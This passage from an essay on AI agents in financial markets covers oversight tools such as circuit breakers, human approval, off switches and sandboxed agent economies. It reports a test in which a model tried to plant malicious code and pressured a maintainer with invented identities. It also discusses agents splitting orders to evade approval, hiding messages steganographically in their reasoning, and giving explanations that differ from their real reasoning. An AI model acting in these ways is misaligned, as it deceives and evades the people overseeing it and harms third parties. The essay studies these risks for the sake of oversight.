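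Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large fall, give people time to work out what is happening. US exchanges stop trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. Brunnermeier objects that AI traders could learn to exploit the rule. They might sell faster as the index neared the limit, or trigger a pause on purpose to trap a rival.

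Another proposal is to require a person's approval for any action above a certain size. If AI agents placed 10,000 orders above that size each day and each took three minutes to check, a firm would need more than 60 people checking them full time. Those people would probably start approving orders without reading them. If the firm raised the threshold, agents could split a large order into smaller ones that don't need approval. And if nobody can understand an order, the person who approves it takes the blame without gaining any control.

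Human approval can still stop an agent when the request is recognizably bad. Brunnermeier reports that in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute described a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused. The testers had turned off some safeguards, so the case doesn't show how often such attempts happen in normal use.

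Finally, Brunnermeier suggests that nobody should release an AI model or an AI-based financial product to the public until the supervisor has a more capable model. He doesn't discuss the serious drawbacks. Supervisors don't build leading AI models, so they would have to get them from the companies they supervise. The rule would also give a few officials the most powerful AI, which is the concentration of power that critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* fear most. And officials who couldn't understand a bank's model might not understand their own more capable model either.

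### Why the off switch is partly an illusion

Switching off one firm's AI is often practical. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and a faster shutdown would have saved most of it. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The EU's AI Act will also require that a person can stop a high-risk AI system. According to Liu, this requirement starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, recommends automated monitors that stop an agent that behaves strangely or call a person.

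Brunnermeier has doubts about switching off AI trading everywhere at once. Automated traders make most of the offers to buy and sell, so without them many investors would find nobody to trade with. Some would also lose protection in the middle of a deal. Suppose a pension fund owns $100 million of shares, and its AI system holds bets that pay out when shares fall. If regulators switch the system off and the fund can't renew those bets, a 10% fall in the market would leave the fund with a $10 million loss it thought it had insured against.

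A society that depends on AI for long enough may become unable to switch it off. Brunnermeier compares this to the decline of cash. As more people pay by card, banks remove cash machines, and the country can't quickly rebuild them when card payments fail. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, he notes, card payments stopped and people could pay only in cash. Several central banks keep emergency supplies of cash for this reason. An off switch for AI likewise works only if something else can take over. This is a large part of Brunnermeier's case for a separate human market, because regulators could switch off the AI venue and move essential trades to the human one.

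This kind of backup takes time and effort to maintain because people have to use it even when they don't need it. A hospital that wants nurses to be able to work without AI has to let them practise regularly, and it will look less efficient than a hospital that doesn't.

### Designing markets for AI agents in advance

People could decide in advance where AI agents may trade and what can pass between them and everyone else, rather than adding safeguards to existing markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and co-authors, develops this idea. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. The permeability of a sandbox economy is the extent to which events inside it can affect the human economy, and vice versa. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often can't supervise them as they act and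 have to set the limits beforehand.

A sealed sandbox would be safe but useless, since nobody outside could benefit from what the agents did. People therefore have to decide how much to let through. Suppose agents can move at most $10 million a day out of the sandbox. If they start stealing from customers and people take three days to notice, outsiders lose at most $30 million through that route, however many trades the agents make. The same cap would also delay an honest agent that needed to deliver $50 million.

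Agents might also find ways around the border, such as persuading someone outside it to make a payment for them. Countries might compete to offer the loosest limits, as they do in Critch's story. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes how to build such markets but does not report on a working one.

Simulated economies are safer still, because they involve no real money. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes that governments use them to test taxes, transfers and market rules before introducing them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, in which some AI agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a business gained far more by answering quickly than by making a better offer. A market designer could address this by collecting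 offers for a minute and showing them all at once.

Tests like this one can reveal a bad rule with little effort, but a good result is less informative because the next version of a model may behave differently. Brunnermeier treats simulations as a way to explore what could go wrong rather than as forecasts.

### When agents' messages become unreadable

People can inspect a market for AI agents only if they can read what the agents tell one another. Reid and colleagues list two ways the messages could become unreadable to people. Agents' messages could drift away from language people understand, or agents could hide messages inside ordinary text (steganography).

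Researchers at Facebook saw the first problem in 2017, when they trained two chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. When both bots learned at the same time, their messages drifted away from normal English, because the training rewarded them for good deals and odd phrases worked just as well. Newspapers reported that the machines had invented a secret language. The researchers' remedy was to let only one bot learn while the other continued to write as people do.

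Hidden messages are harder to spot because the text looks normal. In 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt trained language models to conceal information in their written reasoning. When another model paraphrased the text, almost all the hidden information disappeared. But paraphrasing every message would take time and computing power, so a firm that skipped it could trade faster.

These experiments don't show that agents in real businesses have become unreadable. But the pressure that changed the Facebook bots' language could exist wherever developers reward agents only for results. A law could require agents from different firms to communicate in plain language, but an agent might still leave out the real reason for a decision. Brunnermeier notes that an AI system's explanation of its answer is just another output, and may not match how the system reached that answer.

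Inspectors could test a translation of agents' messages by giving it to a copy of the receiving agent. If the copy acts differently from the agent that received the original messages, the translation has probably left out something that mattered.
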